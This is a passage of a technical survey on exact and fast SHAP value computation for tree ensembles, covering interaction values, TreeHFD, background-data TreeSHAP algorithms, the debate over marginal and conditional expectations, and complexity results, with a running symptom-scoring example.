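The product form for path-dependent trees extends to interactions. At each leaf, the joint effect of a set of features is the leaf's contribution to the baseline, times (q − 1) for each feature in the set, times a weighted average over the other features on the path. For the leaf with value 80, this gives 32 × (2 − 1) × (1.25 − 1) = 8.

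The product is zero unless the path tests every feature in the set, so features that never share a path have no interaction value. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact for marginal interactions. A tree with 64 leaves and six features per path can have at most 64 × 15 = 960 pairs with non-zero interaction values, even if the model has 1,000 features and 499,500 possible pairs.

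*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes interaction values of any order in one pass through each tree. It builds on the polynomials of Linear TreeSHAP and adds two small polynomials for every set of interacting features. For sets of size s, it takes on the order of L·D·C(M − 1, s − 1) steps per tree, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It was about 10,000 times as fast as a naive computation on a credit dataset with 20 features, but no faster on a house-price dataset with eight.

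The quadrature method also works for interactions. Wettenstein and colleagues move the factor (q − 1) of every interacting feature in front of the integral. This lowers the degree of the remaining polynomial, so higher-order interactions never need more quadrature points. Their algorithm considers only features on the current path. In a forest-cover model with 54 features and at most 18 on a path, a feature can be combined with 2.9 million sets of five other features in the whole model, but with at most 6,188 on any one path.

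They timed pairwise interactions for 100 rows, with a limit of 600 seconds:

| Model | TreeSHAP, CPU (s) | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, CPU (s) | GPUTreeShap (s) | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, GPU (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, large | 59.6 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Census, large | 32.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Forest cover, large | 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Clothes, small | 15.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Clothes, large | over 600 | 12.9 | 35.2 | 7.2 |

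On a CPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on the ten models that both finished. On a GPU, it was faster than GPUTreeShap on eight of eleven models but slower on the other three, taking more than twice as long on two of them.

For higher-order interactions, Wettenstein and colleagues compared Python versions of their method, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, and TreeSHAP-IQ on a single row. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 19 to 26 times as fast for three-way interactions. On one forest-cover model, its speedup grew from 12 times for pairs to about 1,200 times for sets of six. Large models are still slow, with three-way interactions for one row taking 38 seconds on the large census model. Neither method finished the large house-price model within the limit.

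### TreeHFD and the Hoeffding decomposition

*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) starts from a condition on the terms instead of a rule for unknown features. It uses the *Hoeffding decomposition*, in which an interaction term must average to zero among all rows that share the values of some of its features. The term is then uncorrelated with those features' main effects, so it contains only what they can't account for.

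For the patient with two linked symptoms, this decomposition gives a main effect of 20 for each symptom and an interaction of 8. The interaction term is 8 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −32 for patients with exactly one. Across the 50 patients with a fever, the interaction terms sum to 40 × 8 − 10 × 32 = 0, as the condition requires. The decomposition depends only on the scores and the data, so it is the same for both trees.

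The TreeHFD algorithm estimates this decomposition from a sample of data. For each tree, it treats each term as constant within the boxes formed by the tree's thresholds and finds the constants by least squares, penalising both prediction errors and violations of the zero-average condition. By default, it includes interactions between at most two features. Its running time grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with tree depth, so forests of deep trees need pruning first.

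Bénard tested TreeHFD on simulated data with six features, all correlated at 0.5, and an outcome of sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ plus noise. The mean squared errors for the two real interaction terms, measured against the Hoeffding decomposition, were 0.04 each for TreeHFD and 0.35 and 0.27 for the pairwise values from XGBoost's TreeSHAP. The TreeSHAP errors were 0.77 and 0.82 against the marginal decomposition and 0.68 and 0.60 against the conditional one, so these path-dependent values were closer to the Hoeffding decomposition than to either of the quantities people usually take them to estimate. But they did not converge to it. TreeSHAP's total error stayed at about 1.2 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

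Bénard compared TreeSHAP with TreeHFD on nine real datasets and found TreeSHAP's terms noisier and more entangled. Bénard measured noise as the variance of each main effect among neighbouring rows, which was at least three times as large for TreeSHAP on every dataset. Bénard measured entanglement as the largest correlation between an interaction and the main effects of its features, which was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD but ranged from 0.13 to 0.9 for TreeSHAP. In a model of California house prices, the variance of the interaction between longitude and latitude was 16% of the variance of the predictions under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD. TreeHFD's main effect for longitude also showed a clear price peak at San Francisco, which TreeSHAP's largely missed.

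Part of the noise probably comes from separating out only the interactions between pairs of features. As in the three-symptom model, the pairwise main effect includes a share of any higher-order terms, so it varies with the values of other features. Lundberg and colleagues saw very little scatter in the main effect of blood pressure in a mortality model whose trees were only three tests deep.

The entanglement result counts less against SHAP interaction values than it appears to, because TreeHFD is designed to minimise these correlations and SHAP interaction values aren't. Removing the correlations can also give a main effect to a feature that acts only through an interaction. For the product x₃x₄ at a correlation of 0.5, the Hoeffding decomposition gives x₃ a main effect of 0.4(x₃² − 1), whereas the marginal decomposition gives it a constant. The marginal decomposition is therefore better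 for finding out how the model combines its inputs, while the Hoeffding decomposition summarises the model's predictions on the data more compactly.

### How many terms a reader can use

A model with ten features has 45 pairs and 1,023 possible terms in all. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* decomposed one bike-rental prediction completely and got 751 non-zero terms (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024).

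Main effects and pairwise interactions often account for most of the variation in a model's predictions. With interactions limited to pairs, TreeHFD left at most 3% of the variance of the predictions unexplained on Bénard's nine datasets. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports that main effects and pairs accounted for more than 80% of the variance on every dataset tested, across four types of model. Both use decompositions that move as much as possible into the lower-order terms. Using the marginal expectation, however, Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest for predicting income relied on interactions of very high order. For one credit applicant, Muschalik and colleagues computed path-dependent interactions of up to seven features and found almost nothing beyond order five, but the remaining terms are still far too many to read.

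Xu and colleagues propose a compromise that sorts the features into groups that interact strongly and gives each group a single number. For the bike-rental prediction, ordinary SHAP values confusingly showed winter raising the predicted demand and the mild temperature lowering it. The grouped explanation attributed the demand to a dry day that was warm for winter, and to a Saturday with little wind. However, a group's number doesn't show how much each feature in it contributed.

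The few user studies suggest that even interactions between two features are hard to read. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for lay users, only a few participants could correctly interpret a heatmap of two interacting features. The participants who tested *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualising interactions, all knew machine learning well but still found the display of interaction effects the hardest part. Muschalik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether higher-order explanations improve people's understanding of a model.

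## The version that averages over background data

The background-data version of TreeSHAP uses a set of complete *reference rows*, usually a sample of the training data, instead of the cover counts in the tree. To find v(S), one replaces each reference row's values for the features in S with those of the row being explained, then runs the resulting hybrid rows through the model. The average output is v(S), which estimates the marginal expectation.

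Lundberg and colleagues introduced this method as Independent Tree SHAP, because it treats the known and unknown features as independent. They call it "interventional" in their software, because it sets a feature to a new value regardless of the other features' values. Some later papers call it Background SHAP.

Shapley values are linear in v, so one can explain a prediction against each reference row separately and average the results. With a single reference row, the attributions divide up the difference between the prediction being explained and the prediction for that row. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives the example of explaining why a model assigns a higher risk of stroke to one person than to another.

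### The two linked symptoms again

We can use the 100 patients with linked symptoms as the reference rows to explain the score of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough. There are only four kinds of reference patient.

| Reference patient | Share | v, nothing known | v, fever known | v, cough known | v, both known | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
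| Fever only | 10% | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 10% | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 40% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 24 | 24 |

If the reference patient has only a fever, for example, cough gets all the credit for raising the score from 0 to 80, because the patient being explained also has a fever.

Every value of v in the table is the model's output for a complete row, or an average of such outputs. The fever-first and cough-first trees have the same output as each other for every complete row, so this version gives 24 and 24 for both, whereas the path-dependent version gave 36 and 12 or the reverse, depending on the tree. Any two models with identical outputs likewise get identical values, so this version has implementation invariance as long as the reference rows stay the same. A tree's structure affects only the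 speed of the calculation.

The attributions depend on the reference set. If it contains only patients with neither symptom, fever and cough each get 40, with a baseline of 0. If it contains all 100 patients, the two symptoms each get 24, with a baseline of 32. Both results are exact, but they measure contributions relative to different baselines.

### Following a pair of rows through a tree

Even with one reference row, the formula for the Shapley value would require running the model on up to 2^M hybrid rows. The algorithm avoids this by working out which hybrid rows can reach each leaf.

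At each branch on the way to a leaf, the algorithm checks which of the two rows would take it. If only the row being explained (the input) would, the tested feature must come from the input. If only the reference row would, the feature must come from the reference row. If both would, either value will do. No hybrid row can reach the leaf if neither row would take one of the branches, or if the path needs the same feature from the input at one test and from the reference row at another.

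For every other leaf, let a be the number of features that must come from the input and b the number that must come from the reference row. Now reveal the input's features in a random order. The hybrid row arrives at the leaf when the last of the a features becomes known, and moves on when the first of the b features does. It gets there at all only if all a features come before all b, which has a probability of a! b!/(a + b)!. Each of the a features is equally likely to be the last of its group, and each of the b features is equally likely to be the first. This gives two weights:

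- each feature that must come from the input gets (leaf value) × (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)!;
- each feature that must come from the reference row gets −(leaf value) × a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)!.

If a and b are both above zero, a leaf's positive and negative contributions cancel in the total. The leaf that the input reaches has b = 0 and adds its full value, while the leaf that the reference row reaches has a = 0 and subtracts its full value. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the two predictions.

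The traversal starts at the root and has three cases at each internal node:

1. If both rows take the same branch, it follows that branch and records nothing.
2. If the rows part at a feature already on record, it follows the row to which it assigned that feature.
3. If the rows part at a new feature, it visits both branches, and assigns the feature to the input on one and to the reference row on the other.

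For the patient with both symptoms and a reference patient with neither, the two rows take different branches at both tests in the fever-first tree. Reaching the leaf with value 80 requires both features from the input, so a = 2 and b = 0, and each symptom gets 80 × ½ = 40. If the reference patient has a fever but no cough, both rows take the same branch at the root. Reaching the leaf then requires only cough from the input, so a = 1 and cough gets 80.

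Negative weights appear when a patient with only a fever meets a reference patient with only a cough. The leaf worth 80 needs the fever from one and the cough from the other, so fever gets 40 and cough gets −40. Both patients score 0, and the attributions come entirely from a hybrid patient with both symptoms. (Hybrid rows can also combine values that never occur together in real data, which is a common objection to the method.)

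### The proof and what else it allows

Laberge and Pequignot note that the original study presented this algorithm without a proof, and they supply one. Linearity first reduces the problem from an ensemble to a single tree, and then to a single path. Features in neither group on that path never affect whether a hybrid row reaches the leaf, so one can leave them out, as in the path-dependent version. The hybrid row then reaches the leaf for exactly one subset of the remaining features, the one with all a features and none of the b. Therefore only one of the 2^(a+b−1) terms in each feature's Shapley formula is nonzero, and the algorithm can look up its weight in a table.

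The proof also covers groups of features. A model may store a patient's blood type as four yes/no columns, and switching these columns one at a time would create patients with two blood types or none. Laberge and Pequignot switch all the columns of a group together and let a and b count groups instead of columns. They also adapt the algorithm to the Shapley–Taylor index, another measure of pairwise interactions. The shapiq package extends the algorithm to interactions of any order.

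The simplest version of the algorithm updates every recorded feature at each leaf. Lundberg and colleagues avoid this loop by passing two running sums up the tree, one for positive and one for negative contributions. At a node where both branches are open, the tested feature gets the positive sum from the input's branch and the negative sum from the reference row's branch. This takes a constant number of steps per node, so explaining one prediction takes on the order of T·R·L steps for R reference rows and T trees with up to L leaves each. The actual number is often lower, because the traversal skips a branch whenever the input and the reference row both take the other one.

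The pseudocode that Lundberg and colleagues published has two mistakes, so Laberge and Pequignot's version is safer to program from. Lundberg's pseudocode passes the two counts to the weight function in the wrong order, and it returns zero for every leaf with a = 0, including the reference row's own leaf. Even with the order corrected, a patient with neither symptom, compared with a patient who has both, would get 0 for each symptom instead of −40.

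### Probabilities and losses

For a boosted classifier, the path-dependent version can explain only the log-odds. Working with one reference row at a time makes it possible to explain a transformed output, such as a probability, because both ends of the comparison are known. For each reference row, the software multiplies the log-odds attributions by

(change in the transformed output) / (change in the log-odds)

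and then averages over the reference rows. The attributions then add up to the predicted probability minus the average probability for the reference rows.

These are no longer exact Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues state that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear transformation, so they use an approximation from Deep SHAP, a method for neural networks. Suppose the reference patient's log-odds are −2, a fever adds 1, and a cough adds 2. The probability rises by 61.2 percentage points, from 11.9% to 73.1%. The approximation divides this rise in the ratio 1 to 2, so fever gets 20.4 points and cough gets 40.8. The exact Shapley values of the probability are 19.0 and 42.1. The approximation is close here, but a check of local accuracy can't detect the error, because both pairs have the same total.

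The same method can explain a model's *loss*, which measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true outcome. If the patient has the disease, the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.31, and the attributions are −0.60 for fever and −1.21 for cough. If the patient is healthy, the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31, and the attributions are 0.40 and 0.79. The two symptoms therefore made the prediction better in the first case and worse in the second. Averaging these attributions over many rows shows which features improve a model's accuracy and which reduce it. Lundberg and colleagues used them to monitor a hospital's model over time.

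In the SHAP package, the options for explaining probabilities and log loss work only with the "interventional" setting.

### How many reference rows to use

The running time is proportional to the number of reference rows, so users usually take a sample, which adds sampling error. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows.

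In the symptom example, the attribution to fever is 80, 40 or 0, depending on the reference patient, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The average of 24 has a standard error of 2.7 with 100 random reference rows, 1.9 with 200 and 0.8 with 1,000. This error is easy to overlook because the software gives the same numbers whenever it runs with the same reference rows.

Lundberg and colleagues used 200 reference rows in their experiments. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows, but if a user passes 1,000, SHAP may not use them all. The part of the package that stores the reference rows has a default limit of 100, and SHAP draws a random subsample from any larger set. Using more rows requires raising the `max_samples` setting.

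For years the package subsampled the data without telling the user. Liu and colleagues pointed to a report of the problem, issue 3461 on the project's GitHub page. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, closed the issue by logging a message when this happens. The message has the level "INFO", which Python hides by default, so many users probably still won't see it.

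Users can also easily choose between the two versions of TreeSHAP by accident. Since version 0.47, from March 2025, the package's default setting has been "auto", which uses the background-data version if the user passes a background dataset and the path-dependent version otherwise. This optional argument can therefore determine whether fever gets 24 or 36.

### Processing all the reference rows together

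The original algorithm explains n predictions against m reference rows by going through all n × m pairs. For a million predictions and 1,000 reference rows, it has to run a billion pairs through every tree. Several newer methods avoid this by grouping the rows.

At a given leaf, the result for a pair depends only on which features' tests each of the two rows passes. Reference rows that pass the same tests are interchangeable there, so it is enough to count them. One can then prepare an answer for every combination of tests that an input might pass. For the leaf worth 80 in the symptom example, there are four:

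| Patient being explained | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 24 | 24 |
| Fever only | 4 | −36 |
| Cough only | −36 | 4 |
| Neither symptom | −16 | −16 |

All the other leaves have a value of 0, so this table contains the complete explanation for any patient. Explaining each patient takes one look-up, however many reference rows went into the table.

Larger trees make the table take more computation to prepare. On a path with d different features, each row can pass or fail the tests in 2^d combinations, so there are 4^d combinations for a pair of rows. If both rows fail the tests on the same feature, no hybrid row reaches the leaf. That leaves three useful cases for each feature (both pass, only the input passes, or only the reference row passes), and so 3^d combinations.

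Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published PLTreeSHAP, an early method of this kind, in 2023. It goes through the reference rows once, then takes on the order of 3^D·D steps per tree for each prediction, regardless of the number of reference rows. Liu and colleagues and later authors credit it with replacing the product n × m with a sum.

FastPD, the method of Liu and colleagues, computes the values of v themselves. First, for each leaf and every set of features, it finds the reference rows that would reach the leaf if the tests on those features were ignored. Then it computes v(S) for a new row by adding up the values of the leaves for which the row passes every test on the features in S, weighting each value by the share of reference rows that pass the remaining tests.

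For example, when only the fever is known, the leaf worth 80 is weighted by the share of all patients who cough, which is one half, so v is 40. The fever-first tree doesn't store this share, but FastPD gets it from the reference rows.

### Woodelf and deeper trees

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, introduced Woodelf, which turns each leaf into a logical condition with a weight. For a patient with only a fever and a reference patient with only a cough, the leaf worth 80 becomes

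80 × (fever AND NOT cough)

where a symptom is true if its value comes from the patient being explained. The two weights given earlier turn such a condition directly into Shapley values, and similar formulas give interaction values and Banzhaf values.

For each leaf, Woodelf counts the reference rows with each combination of passed tests. It calculates the Shapley values for all useful pairs of combinations and stores them in a matrix for each feature. Multiplying these matrices by the counts gives a table like the one above. Woodelf then looks up each row to be explained in this table. It does the exponential step once per leaf, whereas PLTreeSHAP repeats it for every prediction. Woodelf mostly uses standard operations on large arrays, so it can also run on a GPU without special code.

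On a dataset with 127 features, Nadel and Wettenstein used Woodelf to explain 3 million rows against 5 million reference rows, a task with 15 trillion pairs if each were handled separately. Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method on any hardware. Across their two large datasets, it was 16 to 31 times as fast as the best earlier method on a CPU and 24 to 333 times as fast on a GPU.

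The factor of 3^D limits both PLTreeSHAP and Woodelf to fairly shallow trees. At depth 6 it is 729, but at depth 15 it is more than 14 million. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) cites a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13, which is beyond the earlier methods' practical limit of about 12.

Their new version, Woodelf-HD, reduces 3^D to 2^D because some entries in the matrices are sums of others. If both rows pass the tests on a feature, that feature has no effect on whether a hybrid row reaches the leaf. The entry for this case is the sum of the entry where only the input passes and the entry where only the reference row does. For example, suppose the patient coughs and the reference patient doesn't. Cough gets 40 if only the patient has a fever, 40 if only the reference patient does, and 80 if both do. Woodelf-HD therefore stores only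 the 2^d entries for which exactly one of the two rows passes the tests on each feature. It also merges repeated tests of the same feature, as GPUTreeShap does.

On a fraud-detection dataset with trees of depth 12, Woodelf-HD took less than 2 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for Woodelf. It was 33 times as fast as the best earlier method at depth 12 and 162 times as fast at depth 15. The complexity formulas predict that it would be only about 11 and 29 times as fast as Woodelf at those depths, so merging repeated tests and better code probably account for much of the difference. With 50 GB of memory, Woodelf-HD could handle trees up to depth 21, while Woodelf ran out of memory beyond depth 15.

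These methods often make it practical to use the entire training set as the reference set, which removes the error from subsampling. But they don't directly cover probabilities and losses. The correction for those outputs multiplies each reference row's attributions by a factor that depends on the whole ensemble's output for that row. A method that counts reference rows together at each leaf can't apply a separate factor to each row.

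### A formula for symmetric trees

CatBoost's symmetric trees, which use the same test at every node of a level, need no reference rows. Each leaf corresponds to one combination of test results, and its cover is the number of training rows with that combination. Adding up the covers of the matching leaves and dividing by the total gives the share of training rows that pass any subset of the tests.

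A symmetric version of the fever-first tree would test for cough on both sides and have four leaves, with covers of 40, 10, 10 and 40. These are the shares in the first table of this section, so the tree alone is enough to compute the value of 24 for each symptom.

Filom and colleagues apply their formula for these trees by first computing and storing the Shapley values for every leaf, which takes on the order of 6^D·D steps per tree. Explaining a prediction then requires only finding its leaf in each tree and adding up at most D stored numbers per tree. The results equal those of the background-data version with the whole training set as reference rows, so the sampling error depends on the size of the training set rather than that of a smaller sample.

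The preparation takes about 280,000 steps per tree at depth 6 and about 600 million at depth 10, the two ends of the range that CatBoost's documentation recommends.

The table below compares the methods for a single tree, with n predictions to explain, m reference rows, and F different features in the tree. All entries are orders of magnitude.

| Method | Steps per tree | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
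| Original background-data version | n·m·L | Large reference sets |
| PLTreeSHAP | m·L + n·3^D·D | Depth, for every prediction |
| FastPD | (n + m)·2^(D+F) | Depth and number of features in the tree |
| Woodelf | m·L + n·L·D + L·3^D·D | Depth, in the preparation |
| Woodelf-HD | m·L + n·L·D + L·2^D·D² | Depth, but less than for Woodelf |
| Formula for symmetric trees | n·D + 6^D·D | Only for symmetric trees; depth, in the preparation |

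One can convert any other tree into a symmetric tree with the same outputs by adding tests, but the old tree's covers often don't give the counts for the new leaves. Getting those counts requires a background dataset again.

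## Correlated features and the limits of exact computation

The background-data version computes Shapley values for the marginal expectation, but researchers disagree about whether to use that or the conditional expectation. The dispute concerns correlated features, because the two expectations are equal when the features are independent. For a sum of trees, exact marginal values can be computed in polynomial time, whereas exact conditional values are generally intractable.

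### Credit for a symptom that the model doesn't use

Of the same 100 patients as before, 40 have both symptoms, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. This time the model gives 80 points for a fever and doesn't use the cough. The average score is 40, so a patient with both symptoms scores 40 points above average, and the Shapley values divide those points between the fever and the cough.

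Under the marginal expectation, learning about the cough never changes v, so fever gets all 40 points. Under the conditional expectation, knowing that the patient has a cough raises v from 40 to 64, because 80% of the patients who cough have a fever. Cough therefore adds 24 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, while fever adds 40 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second.

| Patient with both symptoms | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation | Path-dependent, tree tests only fever | Path-dependent, tree tests cough, then fever |
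|---|---|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| v with fever known | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| v with cough known | 40 | 64 | 40 | 64 |
| v with both known | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value of fever | 40 | 28 | 40 | 28 |
| Shapley value of cough | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The path-dependent version agrees with the marginal expectation if the tree tests only for fever, and with the conditional expectation if the tree needlessly splits on cough first. Greedy training would normally split on fever, but many random forests consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so needless splits do occur.

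The conditional values look stranger for a patient with a cough and no fever, who scores 0. Fever gets −52 and cough gets +12, although the score would be 0 with or without the cough.

### The case for marginal expectations

Dominik Janzing and colleagues made the best-known argument for marginal expectations in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They treat attribution as a causal question about how setting some of the model's inputs changes its output.

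Changing a model's input for cough doesn't change its input for fever, however often the two occur together in patients. If we set only the known inputs, the others therefore keep their overall distribution, which gives the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation of 64 reflects what an observer would reasonably guess about the fever after learning of the cough, but that inference isn't part of the model's computation.

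"Causal" here refers to how features affect the model's output, not to what causes the disease. A SHAP value of 40 for fever doesn't mean lowering the patient's temperature would reduce the risk.

This argument suits someone who is debugging a model or wants to know which entries affect a score. Deleting the cough from the record would leave the patient's score at 80, which is consistent with the cough's marginal value of 0.

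### The case for conditional expectations

The main objection to marginal expectations is that they depend on predictions for unrealistic inputs. If only the cough is known, half of the hybrid patients have no fever, compared with 20% of the real patients who cough. With stronger correlations, some hybrids combine values that never occur together. The training data contains no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. Kjersti Aas and colleagues, and Christopher Frye and colleagues, developed ways to avoid these inputs by estimating conditional expectations.

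Suppose that half of all patients have both a fever and a cough, and the other half have neither. A model gives the first group a score of 80 and the second a score of 0. The data doesn't determine its score for a patient with only one symptom, but suppose it gives 200 for a fever alone and 0 for a cough alone. For a patient with both symptoms, the marginal Shapley values are then 70 for fever and −30 for cough. The value for cough is negative because of the score for a fever alone, even though no patient has a fever alone. The conditional values are 20 each, regardless of how the model scores patients with only one symptom.

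A random forest can't produce a score of 200 here, because it averages outcomes from the training data. A boosted model adds up corrections from many trees, so an unusual combination of leaves can push its prediction outside the range of those outcomes. Explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated, because someone can change how a model treats such inputs without affecting its predictions for real cases.

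Frye and colleagues also argued, as Zhou and colleagues summarise, that marginal values can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature. In the earlier salary simulation, retraining the model without sex left the pay gap unchanged because working hours were a proxy for sex. The marginal value of sex in that model is exactly zero for everyone, but a conditional value function can assign sex a nonzero value even though it isn't an input.

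But conditional values can't show which of two closely related features a model uses. If fever and cough always occur together, each gets a value of 20 whether the model uses only fever, only cough, or both. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses sex itself, or only working hours, would need the marginal values.

### True to the model or true to the data

In 2020, Hugh Chen and colleagues described the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Marginal values describe how a model responds to its inputs, while conditional values also reflect how the features are related in the population. Zhou and colleagues report that Chen's group concluded the choice depends on the application.

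This seems right for the symptom example. The model does not use the cough, but hearing the cough does change what one expects the score to be, and these are separate questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal values as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of conditional values when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another.

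In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, also from 2020, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi discussed another version besides the conditional and marginal ones, which fills in unknown features from a single reference row. If that row is a patient with neither symptom, the fever in the last table would get 80 instead of 40 or 28. All three versions are Shapley values, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which one to use.

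A method's name is an unreliable guide to which value function it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) distinguishes the value function in each method's definition from the one its algorithm estimates. Kernel SHAP, for example, is defined with the conditional expectation but estimates the marginal one.

### Estimating conditional expectations for trees

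Conditional expectations are hard to estimate even with unlimited computing time. Averaging the predictions over all rows that match the known values works for two yes/no symptoms, but it fails for a feature such as weight recorded to the gram, where every patient may have a different value. Once the weight is known, the only matching row is the patient's own, so v equals the actual prediction. If all M features are like this, whichever comes first in an ordering gets the whole difference from the baseline. Averaged over all orderings, each feature gets 1/M of that difference, regardless of the model.

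One therefore has to make assumptions about the distribution. Aas and colleagues proposed several methods, including one that assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, one that uses a Gaussian copula, and one that estimates the conditional distribution directly from the data. The Gaussian copula allows each feature its own distribution but links the features as a normal distribution would. Frye and colleagues trained a generative model to fill in the unknown features realistically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes the drawback that the generative model also needs to be checked.

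Zhou and colleagues' method estimates conditional expectations with a tree, but replaces the cover fractions that cause the path dependency problem. It works as follows:

1. Fit one small "surrogate" tree to the predictions of the model being explained. Each leaf holds a simple additive model instead of a constant.
2. At each split, pick a few features, such as three, that are strongly related to the result of the test. Train a separate classifier on each combination of them to predict which branch a row takes.
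3. To find v(S), follow the row's own branch wherever the tested feature is known. Elsewhere, get the probability of each branch from the classifier that uses the known features among those picked, or from the cover fraction if none of them is known.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, multiply the result by the leaf's prediction, and add up the leaves.

The cover fraction is 0.5 at the root of the fever-first tree that gives 80 points only for both symptoms. A classifier trained at that root would predict fever with a probability of 0.8 for a patient who coughs. Using this probability instead of the cover fraction raises v from 40 to 0.8 × 80 = 64 when only the cough is known, and each symptom then gets the correct conditional value of 24.

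With three features picked at each split, the method needs eight models per split, including the one that picks the features. A surrogate tree with seven splits needs 56 models, but an ensemble of 500 trees with 63 splits each would need 252,000. This is a good reason to use a surrogate, though the values are then only as accurate as the surrogate's imitation of the original model. The method also has to compute v separately for each subset of features, so Zhou and colleagues let users include only subsets of certain sizes. They report that the method was much more accurate than several established methods in their case studies.

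### Why independent features make trees easy

Researchers have also studied when SHAP values can be computed exactly in polynomial time if the feature distribution is known. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for independent features, computing SHAP values and computing the model's average output are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

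One direction follows from local accuracy, since anyone who has the SHAP values and the prediction can work out the average.

The other direction recovers the SHAP values from averages taken with the features made more common. In Model A, each symptom independently affects half of the patients, and only those with both score 80. For a patient with both symptoms, v is 20 with nothing known, adds up to 80 over the two cases with one symptom known, and is 80 with both known. If the frequency of each symptom rises from ½ to (½ + z)/(1 + z), the new average score satisfies

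(1 + z)² × (average score) = 20 + 80z + 80z²

With z = 1, for example, each symptom affects three quarters of the patients, so the average is 80 × ¾ × ¾ = 45, and 4 × 45 = 180 = 20 + 80 + 80. If the three numbers on the right were unknown, we could find them by calculating the average for three values of z and solving the resulting three equations. The Shapley formula uses only the totals by subset size, and Linear TreeSHAP builds the same kind of polynomial from the leaves of a tree.

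When features are independent, the average output of a tree or a sum of trees is easy to compute leaf by leaf, so computing exact SHAP values takes polynomial time for both.

Computing exact Shapley values for logistic regression is intractable when they explain its predicted probability, even though the model looks simpler. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this even for independent features that are each equally likely to be yes or no. Their proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes the weight of a feature, scaled up so that the model outputs almost exactly 1 if the chosen numbers add up to more than half the total, and almost exactly 0 otherwise. Without any equal splits, the average output would be very close to ½. Each equal split lowers the average by a known amount, so one can calculate the number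 of equal splits from it.

This makes the problem *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A polynomial-time method would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The result also applies to boosted trees, because a boosted classifier whose trees each make one yes/no test is a logistic regression once it converts its log-odds to a probability. Computing exact SHAP values for a boosted classifier's probabilities is therefore intractable in general, even with independent features and trees this small. This helps explain why the SHAP package uses an approximation.

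### What makes a tree's structure special

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent and the yes/no classifier is given as a deterministic and decomposable circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit is *deterministic* if the inputs to an OR gate can never be true at the same time, and *decomposable* if the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature.

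A decision tree fits this description. Each row reaches only one leaf, so adding the leaf probabilities counts nothing twice. The tests of different features on a path are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

Dropping either property makes the problem #P-hard. One example is a list of rules that accepts a patient if at least one rule applies. Several rules can apply to the same patient, so adding up the rules' probabilities would count some patients more than once.

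Approximation doesn't always help. For such rule lists, a known randomised method efficiently estimates the share of accepted cases to any desired accuracy. Arenas and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no comparable method exists for SHAP values, even if each rule only requires one or two features to be present. For rule lists in general, even deciding which of two features has the larger SHAP value is intractable.

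### Why correlation makes conditional values hard

When features are correlated, conditional Shapley values are intractable to compute for almost any model. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard even for a model that outputs the value of one feature.

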